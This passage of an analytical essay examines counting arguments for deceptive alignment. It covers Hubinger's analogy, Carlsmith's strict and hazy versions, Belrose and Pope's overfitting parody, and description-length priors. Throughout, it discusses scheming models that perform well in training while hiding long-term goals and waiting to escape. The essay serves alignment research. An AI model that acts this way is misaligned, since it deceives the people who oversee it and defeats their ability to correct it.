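We can instead draw $w$ and $b$ independently from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output is 1 at $x = 0$ if $b$ is positive, and 1 at $x = 1$ if $w + b$ is positive. On a graph of $w$ against $b$, the lines $b = 0$ and $w + b = 0$ cut the plane into four wedges, one for each function. The wedges for the two constant functions are each 135 degrees wide, and the other two are each 45 degrees wide. The point $(w, b)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so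 the two constant functions together have a share of 270/360, or 3/4.

If $w$ has a standard deviation of $s$ instead of 1, their share is

$$1 - \frac{\arctan s}{\pi}$$

which can be anything between 1/2 and 1. If we write the two inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the network can still compute the same four functions, but the share becomes $1 - 2\arctan(s)/\pi$, which can be anything between 0 and 1.

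| Standard deviation of $w$ | Constant functions, inputs 0 and 1 | Constant functions, inputs −1 and +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 97% | 94% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 6% |

Relabelling the inputs is enough to change the answer. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, similarly interpret the chord paradox as a proof that probabilities based on indifference can change under relabelling.

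This becomes a toy alignment problem if $x$ is 0 during training and 1 afterwards, and an output of 1 counts as good behaviour. The table then shows what share of the networks that behave well in training continue to behave well afterwards. That share ranges from 6% to 97%, depending only on the scale of one weight and the labels on the input.

### Looking good and being good

The figure of 3/4 follows from a general rule about correlated quantities, since $b$ and $w + b$ have a correlation of about 0.71. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, uses the same rule in a model of AI systems as collections of traits (the paper calls them beliefs). Each trait has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Both are normally distributed around zero, with correlation $\rho$. The share of traits that score well but do harm is then

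$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

Half of all traits score well, so the harmful share of those is twice this number.

| Correlation between score and value | Score well but do harm, of all traits | Do harm, of those that score well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.99, about one in 22 of the traits that score well is harmful. The correlation alone determines these shares only because the model centres both quantities on zero. With a correlation of 0, 50% of the traits that score well are harmful, but this would rise to 84% if the traits' average value were one standard deviation below zero.

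Selection changes the shares again. Eicher simulated populations in which models with better test scores left more copies. When scores and harm had a correlation of 0, traits that score well but do harm rose from about 25% of all traits to 35%, because selection removed low-scoring traits whether or not they were harmful. The formula describes the traits before selection, so it would have predicted this result poorly.

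### Rescaling a network without changing it

Measuring volume in larger networks brings a further problem, because many different weight settings compute the same function. A ReLU unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $c$ turns $x$ into $c \cdot \max(0, ax)$. Doubling $a$ and halving $c$ leaves the output unchanged for every $x$. The same is true of a whole layer if we multiply all its incoming weights and biases by a positive number and divide all its outgoing weights by the same number. Laurent Dinh and co-authors used this symmetry in 2017 to show that the loss around a trained network can become much steeper without changing what the network computes.

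Rescaling the weights also changes volumes. A network that reads 28-by-28-pixel images, with 100 hidden units and ten outputs, has 78,500 weights and biases going into the hidden units and 1,000 weights coming out of them. Doubling the incoming weights and biases and halving the outgoing weights multiplies the volume of any region by 2^77,500, or about 10^23,330, but each network in the enlarged region computes exactly the same function as its counterpart in the original.

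Adding up all the weight settings that compute roughly the same function doesn't help. For the single unit, the positive values of $a$ and $c$ whose product lies between 0.9 and 1.1 form an endless, narrowing strip with infinite area. The strip for products between 1.9 and 2.1 also has infinite area, so the ratio of the two areas is undefined.

As with the wine and water, this problem has too many symmetries for Jaynes's approach, which would require a probability distribution that rescaling leaves unchanged. No such distribution exists. Repeatedly doubling $a$ and halving $c$ moves the networks with $a$ between 1 and 2 to the band between 2 and 4, then to the band between 4 and 8, and so on. All these bands would need the same probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

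The distribution that developers use to set the initial weights avoids this problem. If $a$ and $c$ are normal draws with mean 0, the distribution of their product depends only on the product of their standard deviations. Doubling the standard deviation of $a$ and halving that of $c$ therefore leaves every function's share unchanged. Rescaling is a problem for the assumption that equal volumes should have equal probability, but not for a distribution that describes a real random draw and is rescaled along with the weights.

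Training is more sensitive. The slope of the loss in the direction of $a$ is proportional to $c$, so doubling $a$ and halving $c$ halves the training steps in $a$. Two networks that start out computing the same function can therefore end up computing different ones.

### Five measures compared

Researchers have used at least five measures when discussing the share of possible models. For the toy alignment problem, we can calculate under each measure what share of the networks that output 1 at $x = 0$ also output 1 at $x = 1$.

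The first two measures, uniform over functions and standard normal over initial weights, give 50% and 75%, as before.

If we measure the aligned share near a trained model by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each weight, the answer depends on which model training produced. The share is 93% around a network with $w = 0$ and $b = 1$, but only 8% around one with $w = -2$ and $b = 1$, even though both behave equally well in training.

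One way to weight programs by length is to write them in a language with four symbols (0, 1, $x$ and NOT), drawing symbols with equal probability until the expression is complete. Each extra symbol makes a program a quarter as likely. "Always 1" has a probability of 1/3 and "reverse $x$" has 1/15, so the share is 5/6, or 83%. If the language also had a single symbol for "reverse $x$", the share would be 50%.

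For training outcomes, the weights start as draws from a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the squared difference between $wx + b$ and 1. Because $x$ is always 0 during training, the loss does not depend on $w$, so gradient descent moves $b$ to 1 and leaves $w$ at its starting value. The network then behaves well at $x = 1$ if $w$ is above −1, which happens 84% of the time. With a target of 2 instead of 1, the figure would be 98%.

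| Measure | What gets more weight | Share that stays good | What the share depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over functions | Nothing: all functions count equally | 50% | Which inputs the list includes |
| Initial weights | Functions that many random networks compute | 75% | Architecture, scale of the weights, coding of the inputs |
| Weights near a trained model | Functions close to that model | 93% | The model chosen and the size of the changes |
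| Programs by length | Functions with short programs | 83% | The programming language |
| Training outcomes | Functions that training often reaches | 84% | Data, loss, method and starting point |

The distribution of training outcomes is the only measure under which the share of aligned models is the probability that training produces one, because the preference ratio in the odds identity is then 1 by definition. The only direct way to estimate this share for a large model is to train many such models, which would be extremely expensive. The other measures are useful to the extent that they approximate the distribution of training outcomes. How closely they do so is a factual question about training, and arguments about which measure is most natural can't settle it.

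### Do nearly all measures agree?

Defenders of the narrow-target argument can accept most of this and still hold that aligned goals are rare by every reasonable measure, so the choice of measure makes no practical difference. One defender takes this position in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

In a forum debate in May 2026, a critic of counting arguments used Bertrand's paradox to argue that "random" has no meaning until we know how the sampling works. On this view, moving from complicated minds to a space of goals can distort proportions, just as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A defender replied that almost none of the many ways to spread our uncertainty over possible minds give much probability to minds that value human happiness. For example, the defender said, some of the possible weight settings of an enormous transformer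 (the type of network behind most language models) would be superintelligent, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly unless very specific information were built into the distribution. The critic answered that counting distributions in this way is itself a counting argument and has the same weakness.

The critic is logically right. Shackel considers being indifferent between measures, which he calls "meta-indifference", and finds that Bertrand's paradox returns. To say what most measures imply, we need a measure on the set of measures, and there are again many to choose from. In the cube factory, for example, each positive power $p$ of the length gives a measure, with the answer $(1/2)^p$. If we average the answers over powers spread evenly between 0 and 1, we get 72%, but if we spread them evenly between 0 and 100, we get 1.4%.

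But the defender only needs to check that a few measures with some independent justification agree, which is an ordinary test of robustness and doesn't require a claim about most measures. There is also good reason to expect agreement, because human values seem to take a lot of information to specify, and we have no reason to expect a measure that contains no information about people to favour those values. The defender is probably right that friendly goals have a tiny share under such measures.

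But training does provide the very specific information about people that the defender said friendly goals would require. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further on desired behaviour. This information may be the wrong kind, or it may shape models' knowledge more than their goals, but we can't tell using a measure that excludes it.

The defender put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at about one in 10^9999, then raised it to perhaps 20% for a network built on a model trained on text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The defender made these numbers up for illustration, but nearly all of the change in them comes from training, so someone who accepted them would learn very little about the final odds from the original count.

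The critic drew an analogy with biology. Of all the genomes that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. The analogy is a good objection to relying on the count alone, but it is not a reason for optimism. We know that evolution favours legs because we have seen the results, but we have not seen what training favours in a superintelligence. The critic conceded this, and also accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, which gets weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. By that standard, a count over the initial weights of a real architecture deserves more attention than a count over every goal that someone could write down.

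## The counting argument for deceptive alignment and the overfitting objection

Defenders of the counting argument for deceptive alignment can accept that capable networks are rare and that training produces them anyway. They and their critics disagree about whether training is most likely to produce the most common kind of capable model.

### Christ, Luther and Pascal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes an agent whose developers wanted it to fetch a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the level, so the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin around solves that problem, and Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually correct every such mistake in the same way. A model that still does well after these corrections must understand exactly what its developers want, but it could do what they want for various reasons.

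Hubinger illustrates the possible reasons with an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it carefully. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but obeys because he fears hell. All three behave equally well, and Pascal corresponds to the deceptively aligned model.

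Hubinger then counts them. There is essentially one Christ, because a copy of God's values has to be right in every detail. There are several Luthers, because a Luther could follow any of several equivalent Bibles. There are a huge number of Pascals, because almost any long-term goal gives a person a reason to stay out of hell.

Christs, Luthers and Pascals all behave well in training, so which one results depends on the training method's *inductive biases*, meaning whatever besides the data makes it favour one solution over another. Hubinger gives an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then has to sort the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but networks consistently sort by colour. Hubinger's talk uses the count as a first attempt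 to guess which of the three kinds of model training favours, on the idea that a model from a larger class takes fewer bits to specify.

The counting argument covers only one of the talk's two scenarios, the one in which training produces much the same model whatever happens early on. For the other, in which the path training takes affects the result, Hubinger gives an argument that does not depend on how many deceptively aligned models there are. He argues that a small change can turn a model's rough goals into long-term ones. The model then has a reason to do as well as it can in training, so gradient descent strongly favors the change.

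### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith works with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. A model could do well because it wants gold coins in that episode, because it wants something that nearly always goes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. It could also want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, and collect coins now in order to gain power later. The argument then runs as follows:

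1. Models that do well without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals would make a model scheme, and therefore do well.
3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the *strict counting argument* and does not endorse it. The step makes sense if SGD is equally likely to select any individual model, or if we have no idea which individual models it favours. But SGD may favour a whole class of models. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. In the odds identity, the strict argument sets the preference ratio to 1 without justification.

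Carlsmith finds a looser version, the *hazy counting argument*, more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid all of them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The count is used only to show that scheming is worth taking seriously. Carlsmith contrasts scheming with the case of a model that plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. That model would also do well, but it needs one very particular goal, so Carlsmith would not give the possibility significant weight.

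Carlsmith describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, and admits that it may seem convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously. It is also imprecise, since "substantial weight" could mean 5% or 50%. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, and bases a decent part of that estimate on some version of the counting argument. The estimate applies to a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has had standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

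Premise 2 holds only if scheming helps a model achieve its goals, and Carlsmith is unsure that it does. A schemer's goals may keep drifting during training however well it behaves, because their content no longer affects its performance. A model gains little by protecting a goal it will lose anyway. Some models would still have a motive to scheme, such as one that wants AI systems in general to gain power, whatever they value. But that goal is much more specific than "anything long-term", so relying on it makes the class of schemers smaller. If scheming rarely helps a model achieve its goals, the counting argument fails whatever measure is chosen.

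Carlsmith also argues that the number of schemer-like goals could affect which goal SGD gives a model. If a model's goal is still imperfect when it realizes it is in training, SGD might then move it to the nearest goal that earns full reward. If schemer-like goals are very common, that nearest goal may well be schemer-like.

This advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If goals are scattered at random through a space of $k$ dimensions, making them $N$ times as common brings the nearest one closer by a factor of about $N^{1/k}$. With Carlsmith's illustrative figure of $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for each non-schemer-like goal, the nearest schemer-like goal is about 1,000 times closer than the nearest non-schemer-like one in 10 dimensions, but only twice as close in 100 dimensions and 7% closer in 1,000. Carlsmith also points out that earlier training has pushed the model towards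 goals that earn reward honestly. In a space with many dimensions, starting even modestly closer to those goals could outweigh an enormous difference in numbers.

### The parody

A network *overfits* if it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument about overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, more networks overfit than do well on new examples, so training should produce a network that overfits.

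Before deep learning took off, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook that uses curves to illustrate the problem. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting other points.

Their main example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100 million possible problems. The sum can be anything from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one of these answers to each problem, so the number of functions is $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$.

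The training set contained 992 problems. A function that answers all of them correctly can give any answer to the other 99,999,008. If we pick one of these functions at random, it has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each of the other problems right, so on average it solves about 5,000 of them, or 0.005%.

| Functions | Number or share |
| --- | --- |
| All functions | 1.1 × 10^430,100,828 |
| Functions that fit the 992 training problems | 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 |
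| Share of the fitting functions that solve more than half of the other problems | about 10^−185,000,000 |
| Share of the fitting functions that solve all of them | about 10^−430,096,561 |

Belrose and Pope write that standard software could not compute the share of functions that generalise to more than half of the other problems. The estimate in the table uses logarithms instead. If training picked at random from the functions that fit the training data, the network would almost certainly fail to generalise. But the network in their example, from 2022 work by Caballero and colleagues, did generalise to problems outside the training set.

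Counting functions also leads to the wrong prediction that wider networks generalise worse, because a wider network can compute more functions and most of the extra ones do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, provided developers adjust the initial weights and the learning rate to the width.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent them can't be why networks generalise. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on test data that neither part of the loss had used. On one task, ordinary SGD produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy, while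 bad solutions nearby scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%. Bad solutions are therefore often close to the path that SGD takes, but SGD avoids them. These experiments don't measure how much of weight space the bad solutions fill.

Belrose and Pope conclude that it is generally unsound to infer that training will probably produce a property because more networks have it, and they attribute the error to the principle of indifference. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version of the counting argument. There are many ways to overfit and still do well in training, so the same reasoning would have led us to give overfitting substantial weight, but the evidence now shows that it rarely happens. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

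Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, endorsed the objection. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) calls Belrose and Pope's post excellent and says the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence for scheming. Turner now describes the two papers containing those theorems as irrelevant counting arguments too. But Turner is criticizing the claim that ordinary pretraining and a little human feedback will produce schemers on their own. The criticism does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which are much closer to the models in Carlsmith's 25% estimate.

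Turner also explains the mistake differently, arguing that both the original argument and the parody count functions when they should measure how much of parameter space leads to each kind of behaviour. If that is right, the parody shows only that counting functions is the wrong method, and leaves open whether a better one would favour schemers.

### Counting weight settings instead of functions

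Hubinger made the same distinction in reply. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said his own arguments had always been about *parameterisations*, the different ways of writing a function down in a network's weights or in a program.

To explain the difference, Hubinger asked readers to find the mistake in a counting argument about data points that lie on a straight line. The argument is that there is only one way to continue the line, but a learner that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere, so we should expect it to memorise. Hubinger says the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to continue the line. Only one *function* does so, but a huge number of programs compute that function, because one can add comments or other useless text to any of them without changing what it does.

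A commenter quantified this by comparing a network to a program with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. A table of memorised answers takes up half the memory and leaves 4 million bits free, which can be filled in $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ ways. A short algorithm that solves the problem properly takes up a kilobyte and leaves 7,992,000 bits free, which can be filled in $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ ways. Programs that generalise therefore outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of about $10^{1{,}200{,}000}$, so the parody's third step, that there are more ways to overfit, is false under this count.

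Real networks behave at least roughly like this, as Valle Pérez and colleagues showed with random draws for a small network. The parody therefore decisively refutes giving every function equal probability, but it doesn't refute every argument that starts from a count. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though most conceivable values are wrong. A count of every possible sequence of tosses would give the right answer if each sequence were weighted by its actual probability.

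Hubinger's reply less clearly supports the argument about scheming. Turner objected that "essentially one Christ" makes no sense as a count of weight settings, because every network has many symmetries that change its weights but not its behaviour. Hubinger answered that this was a simplified explanation for a talk, but the simplification affects the result. A single goal can correspond to a far larger region of weight space than a million other goals combined, so we can't infer from "one Christ and many Pascals" which region is larger.

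Turner also pointed out that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make the count, and Hubinger had agreed. Defenders of the argument need a measure under which networks generalise as well as real ones do and most of the networks that do well are schemers. Counting weight settings may meet the first requirement, but Hubinger has not shown that it meets the second.

The commenter's megabyte example shows how unsettled that second requirement is. Some programs solve the problem properly on anything resembling the training data and do something else on other inputs. Such programs are $2^{800}$ times rarer than ones that always solve the problem if recognising the training data takes an extra 800 bits, but only about 1,000 times rarer if it takes 10. The commenter concluded that there is no strong counting argument against odd behaviour outside training if a simple boundary separates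 training inputs from other inputs. This count penalises a model for treating training as special, but not for having a strange goal that leads to good behaviour in training anyway.

Another commenter proposed counting the predictions that a trained network makes internally. To do well on long tasks, a network has to predict many things about the distant future, but it needs only one accurate prediction of its own reward. If training turned a randomly chosen prediction into the model's goal, the goal would probably be about the distant future, and the model would have a reason to scheme. This improves on listing conceivable goals, because the predictions would be real parts of the network. But the argument still assumes that training picks a goal in something like this way, which the commenter accepted one could reasonably dispute.

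### How much the failure on overfitting should count

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith defends the hazy counting argument rather than the strict one. He argues that it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had seen the evidence, so learning that networks don't overfit does not by itself make scheming unlikely.

To support this, Carlsmith returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If this is all we know, Carlsmith thinks the numbers are enough reason to take seriously the hypothesis that Bob will choose a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and went to play golf, although counting the options would have led us to guess a cinema. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the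 restaurant much, since Bob's choice of golf isn't evidence about what he likes to eat.

But the golf outing should change our guess a little, because it is evidence about whether Bob's choices depend on how many places of each type there are. Suppose we start out undecided about whether he chooses each type in proportion to its number of places or is equally likely to choose any type. The probability that he chooses a Chinese restaurant is then 62%. After the golf outing it falls to 46%, and after three surprises of the same size to 34%. Neural networks have generalised on far more than three tasks, so by this reasoning the number of schemers should have lost most of its influence on our estimate.

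But the probability levels off at one third and would not approach zero no matter how often Bob surprised us. When counting predicts his choices badly, we learn that the numbers are a poor guide to those choices, but not that he dislikes Chinese food. The figure of one third comes from dividing the restaurants into three types, which is arbitrary, as the paradoxes of indifference would lead us to expect. Carlsmith is therefore right that the success of deep learning does not by itself show a bias against schemers, though he seems too unconcerned about what it implies for counting.

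To infer from generalisation that scheming is unlikely, one needs a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. Carlsmith considers a few candidates, such as behaving consistently in training and afterwards. A schemer might have that property, since it pursues the same goal in both. Another candidate is simplicity, but then one has to work out whether schemers are simpler. Either way, the argument now depends on the actual biases of training, which Carlsmith considers a more interesting question than counting. He is happy to give counting arguments less attention if there is good evidence about those biases.

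Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. One commenter replied that the biases almost certainly have nothing to do with what people want. When a network generalises badly, engineers work out what was missing from the data, add it and try again. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had already worked hard on methods to avoid overfitting, so the success of those methods doesn't show that overfitting was never a reasonable worry.

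Human selection of training methods cannot justify the uniform measure over functions. If every method picked a fitting function uniformly at random, choosing the best of a million methods would raise the chance of success at most a millionfold, which would close only six of the gap's about 185 million orders of magnitude. But selection does weaken the analogy between overfitting and scheming. Engineers can detect overfitting in minutes by testing a network on held-out examples, and they have had decades to discard the methods that cause it. They have no equally reliable test for scheming, so they have not been able to do the same for methods that cause scheming.

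### Schemers pass the tests that overfitters fail

In a later discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reviewer supported the parody with a follow-up to the coin experiment. The agent had learned to go right instead of fetching the coin, but it improved when developers placed the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training episodes. A vast number of strange rules would have fitted those episodes equally well, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. The reviewer took this as evidence that the existence of many ways to do well in training is a poor guide to what networks learn.

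The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the coin agent was far too simple to scheme. A sufficiently capable model with almost any goal could work out that giving the right answers in training serves that goal. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has learned to go right, but not one that recognizes the test and gets the coin in order to pass. After reading Byrnes's objections, the reviewer sharply lowered their very high rating of the original post.

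The addition example illustrates the difference. Suppose a network adds correctly except on 100 of the 100 million problems. A test of 10,000 random problems has only about a 1% chance of including any of those 100. About 10^430 functions are correct on all the other problems, and only one of them is also correct on these 100. Passing the test rules out ordinary overfitting, but almost all the functions that remain still get some problems wrong.

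This argument gives every function equal probability, an assumption the addition experiment has already discredited, so it is not a reason to expect 100 hidden errors. But it shows that networks can generalise extremely well on every test we give them while the evidence leaves open how they behave on other inputs. A schemer would also have a reason to wait for the right moment to misbehave, so more random tests might not help.

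Byrnes agrees that most possible networks cannot plan long-term or deceive effectively, and that a count would be evidence against these abilities. But the counting argument is about powerful systems that already have them, so the rarity of the abilities does not affect the comparison. If models cannot scheme for some other reason, Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger. He was also unsure that "every goal leads to good answers" is a useful way to think about the best language models of the time.

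One premise of Carlsmith's version therefore remains plausible, namely that many more long-term goals than short-term ones would lead a capable model to do well, as long as scheming pays off. Schemer-like goals would then be more numerous. The argument fails at the next step because it needs a measure of how likely training is to produce each goal, and no one in the exchange supplied one. The hazy argument can still serve mainly as a reason to investigate scheming, but it provides little support for a 25% probability of scheming over, say, 5%.

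Belrose and Pope's 0.1% doesn't follow either, because rejecting a bad reason to expect scheming leaves its probability open. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* is sceptical of confident predictions about AI motives in both directions. To justify a figure that low, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence that training works against schemers, and they offer some. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. This is a better argument than the parody because it relies on a known bias of training. But Carlsmith's point about consistency applies to it too. A schemer's behaviour may change abruptly while its goal and its way of planning stay the same, so we would have to know whether the bias acts on a model's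 visible outputs or on the computation that produces them.

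## Weighing goals by simplicity instead of counting them

Hubinger defends the counting argument by counting programs. Simple behaviour gets a higher count because a short program leaves more of a computer's memory free to vary. Counting programs therefore also weighs goals by *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. Whether this favours schemers depends on how many bits an aligned goal takes and how heavily training penalises each bit.

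### Free bits

Suppose a computer reads its program from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ignores everything after the program's end. A given $n$-bit program then has probability $2^{-n}$. Counting tapes gives the same result. Of the roughly one million possible 20-bit tapes, 4,096 start with a given 8-bit program, because the other 12 bits can be anything, but only 256 start with a given 12-bit program. For each bit shorter a program is, twice as many tapes start with it.

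In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes applies this to goals. "The goal is" can be completed with any word in the dictionary, so it covers many more goals than "The goal is helpfulness". It is also the shorter string. If the computer takes whatever random bits come next as its goal, a program that leaves the goal open is simpler than one that fixes it.

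In the same discussion, in 2024, Hubinger gave a formal sketch of the argument. A model consists of a world model (its representation of how things work), a search procedure that looks for actions serving its goal, and the goal itself. The world model takes $n$ bits and the search procedure $m$ bits, whether or not the model is deceptive. The simplest aligned goal takes $a$ bits. A deceptive model needs $l$ bits to have a long-term goal at all, and another $b$ bits say which one. Since any long-term goal will do, those $b$ bits are free, and the ratio of the two classes is

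$$\frac{\mu(\text{deceptive})}{\mu(\text{aligned})} = \frac{2^{-(n+m+l)}}{2^{-(n+m+a)}} = 2^{a-l}$$

For example, let $a = 10$, $l = 6$ and $b = 8$. The world model and the search procedure cancel, so the table leaves them out.

| Goal | Bits that must be right | Versions | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The aligned goal | 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| One particular long-term goal | 14 | 1 | 1/16,384 |
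| Any long-term goal | 6 | 256 | 1/64 |

Each long-term goal is 16 times less likely than the aligned one, but together they are 16 times more likely.

The sketch doesn't predict overfitting. A program that memorises its training data can also behave arbitrarily on other inputs, but it needs a great many bits to store the memorised answers. A schemer needs only $l$ bits before the rest are free. So the sketch provides what the counting argument lacked, a measure under which programs generalise well and, if $l$ is smaller than $a$, most of the successful ones scheme. Hubinger grants that one could contest this assumption, though he suspects that an aligned goal takes more bits than even a fully specified deceptive one.

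Another commenter pointed out that the sketch includes only one goal that leads to good performance without scheming. There could be many, such as wanting something that nearly always accompanies reward, and some of them might be safe enough in practice. With 16 such goals of 10 bits each, the non-schemers' total weight is also 1/64, so the schemers no longer have an advantage. Hubinger agreed that he had simplified this.

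### What counting adds to the weights

Zack Davis, the reviewer who had brought up the coin experiment, asked what counting adds once goals have weights. Inferring that your lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose relies on every ticket having the same chance. A defender of the argument answered that you multiply the number of possibilities by the relative probability of each.

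In the example, this means multiplying 256 by 1/16. The result depends on both the count and the penalty per bit. If each extra bit made a goal four times less likely instead of two, each long-term goal would be 256 times less likely than the aligned goal, so all the long-term goals together would be exactly as likely as the aligned one. If each extra bit made a goal eight times less likely, the aligned goal would be 16 times as likely as all the long-term goals together.

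Davis had expected training to favour the simplest goal that fits the data, and it would if the penalty on complexity were steep enough. But that helps only if the intended goal is the simplest one, and Davis had acknowledged that it need not be. Byrnes replied that the simplest goal of all, perhaps something like "blackness", would be terribly misaligned, and that a model with that goal could still do well in training if it were able to scheme.

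Belrose objected that giving short programs exponentially more probability is a substantive assumption, not indifference. Hubinger answered that these probabilities follow from treating each bit on the tape as a fair coin toss. The math is correct, but it doesn't show that SGD selects models this way. Belrose's other objection is harder to answer: training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger says he usually works with algorithms of fixed size anyway, and that the formalism is easy to adapt. Even so, someone would have to show that each extra bit of program length halves a program's probability in a real network.

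The choice of programming language also matters. Carlsmith notes that theorists often ignore it because switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant, but he isn't sure the constant is harmless here. It matters in the example, where a language with a built-in word that shortened the aligned goal by four bits would eliminate the schemers' advantage. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm.

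He also warns against using "simple" to mean "likely". If everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" takes about one bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. These amounts only restate the probabilities. In Hubinger's sketch, the class of schemers is simple in this sense even when each schemer is more complicated than an honest model. Experiments with small random networks find a preference for simple functions, but they compare whole functions of a few binary inputs, not the goals of a planner.

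### A pointer instead of a description

The case for a small $l$ and a large $a$ is that any simple long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme, while an aligned goal has to describe what people want. Carlsmith tried to estimate how much capacity a schemer saves by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so a model that didn't need the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of its capacity.

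But a schemer also has to know what its developers count as honest, or it couldn't pass as honest. The only additional thing an aligned model needs is a connection between that knowledge and its actions. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes how training might make this connection. A model that collects gold coins starts with a crude coin detector that makes mistakes. As its world model improves, it comes to represent gold coins more accurately than the detector does. Gradient descent can then improve performance by replacing the detector with a *pointer* to that part of the world model. Hubinger calls the resulting model a Martin Luther, meaning one that wants to find out what its developers intend and do it.

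Carlsmith asks whether a pointer to a complex concept takes more parameters than a pointer to a simple one. His example of a complex concept is *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, which probably takes more parameters to represent than pleasure does. But once a model understands both, pursuing one need not take more parameters than pursuing the other. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50 bits are enough to point to any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the shortest possible pointer saves at most around 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

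In Hubinger's sketch, though, a saving of 50 bits makes a goal 2^50 times as likely, however large the rest of the model is. Carlsmith thinks simplicity matters mainly because it frees parameters for other uses, and on that view saving 50 parameters out of a trillion makes almost no difference. They therefore disagree less about how many bits schemers save than about how strongly SGD favors saving a bit, which Carlsmith's estimate doesn't settle.

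Addresses can also differ in length. If the concepts that training makes prominent get short addresses, the intended goal may have one of the shortest. A five-bit address would give it a weight of 1/32. All other goals together could then have a weight of at most 31/32, so they could be at most 31 times as likely, however many there are. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an analysis from late 2025 of how training selects motives, cites this prominence as a reason intended motives might start with a high probability. Carlsmith adds that prominence also favors the goal of earning reward, which is neither aligned nor necessarily a form of scheming.

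If SGD were strongly biased toward simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, SGD should produce models with that goal even when training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. Such a bias would also weaken a schemer's motive, since a model has less reason to protect its goal by performing well in training if training will keep simplifying that goal anyway.

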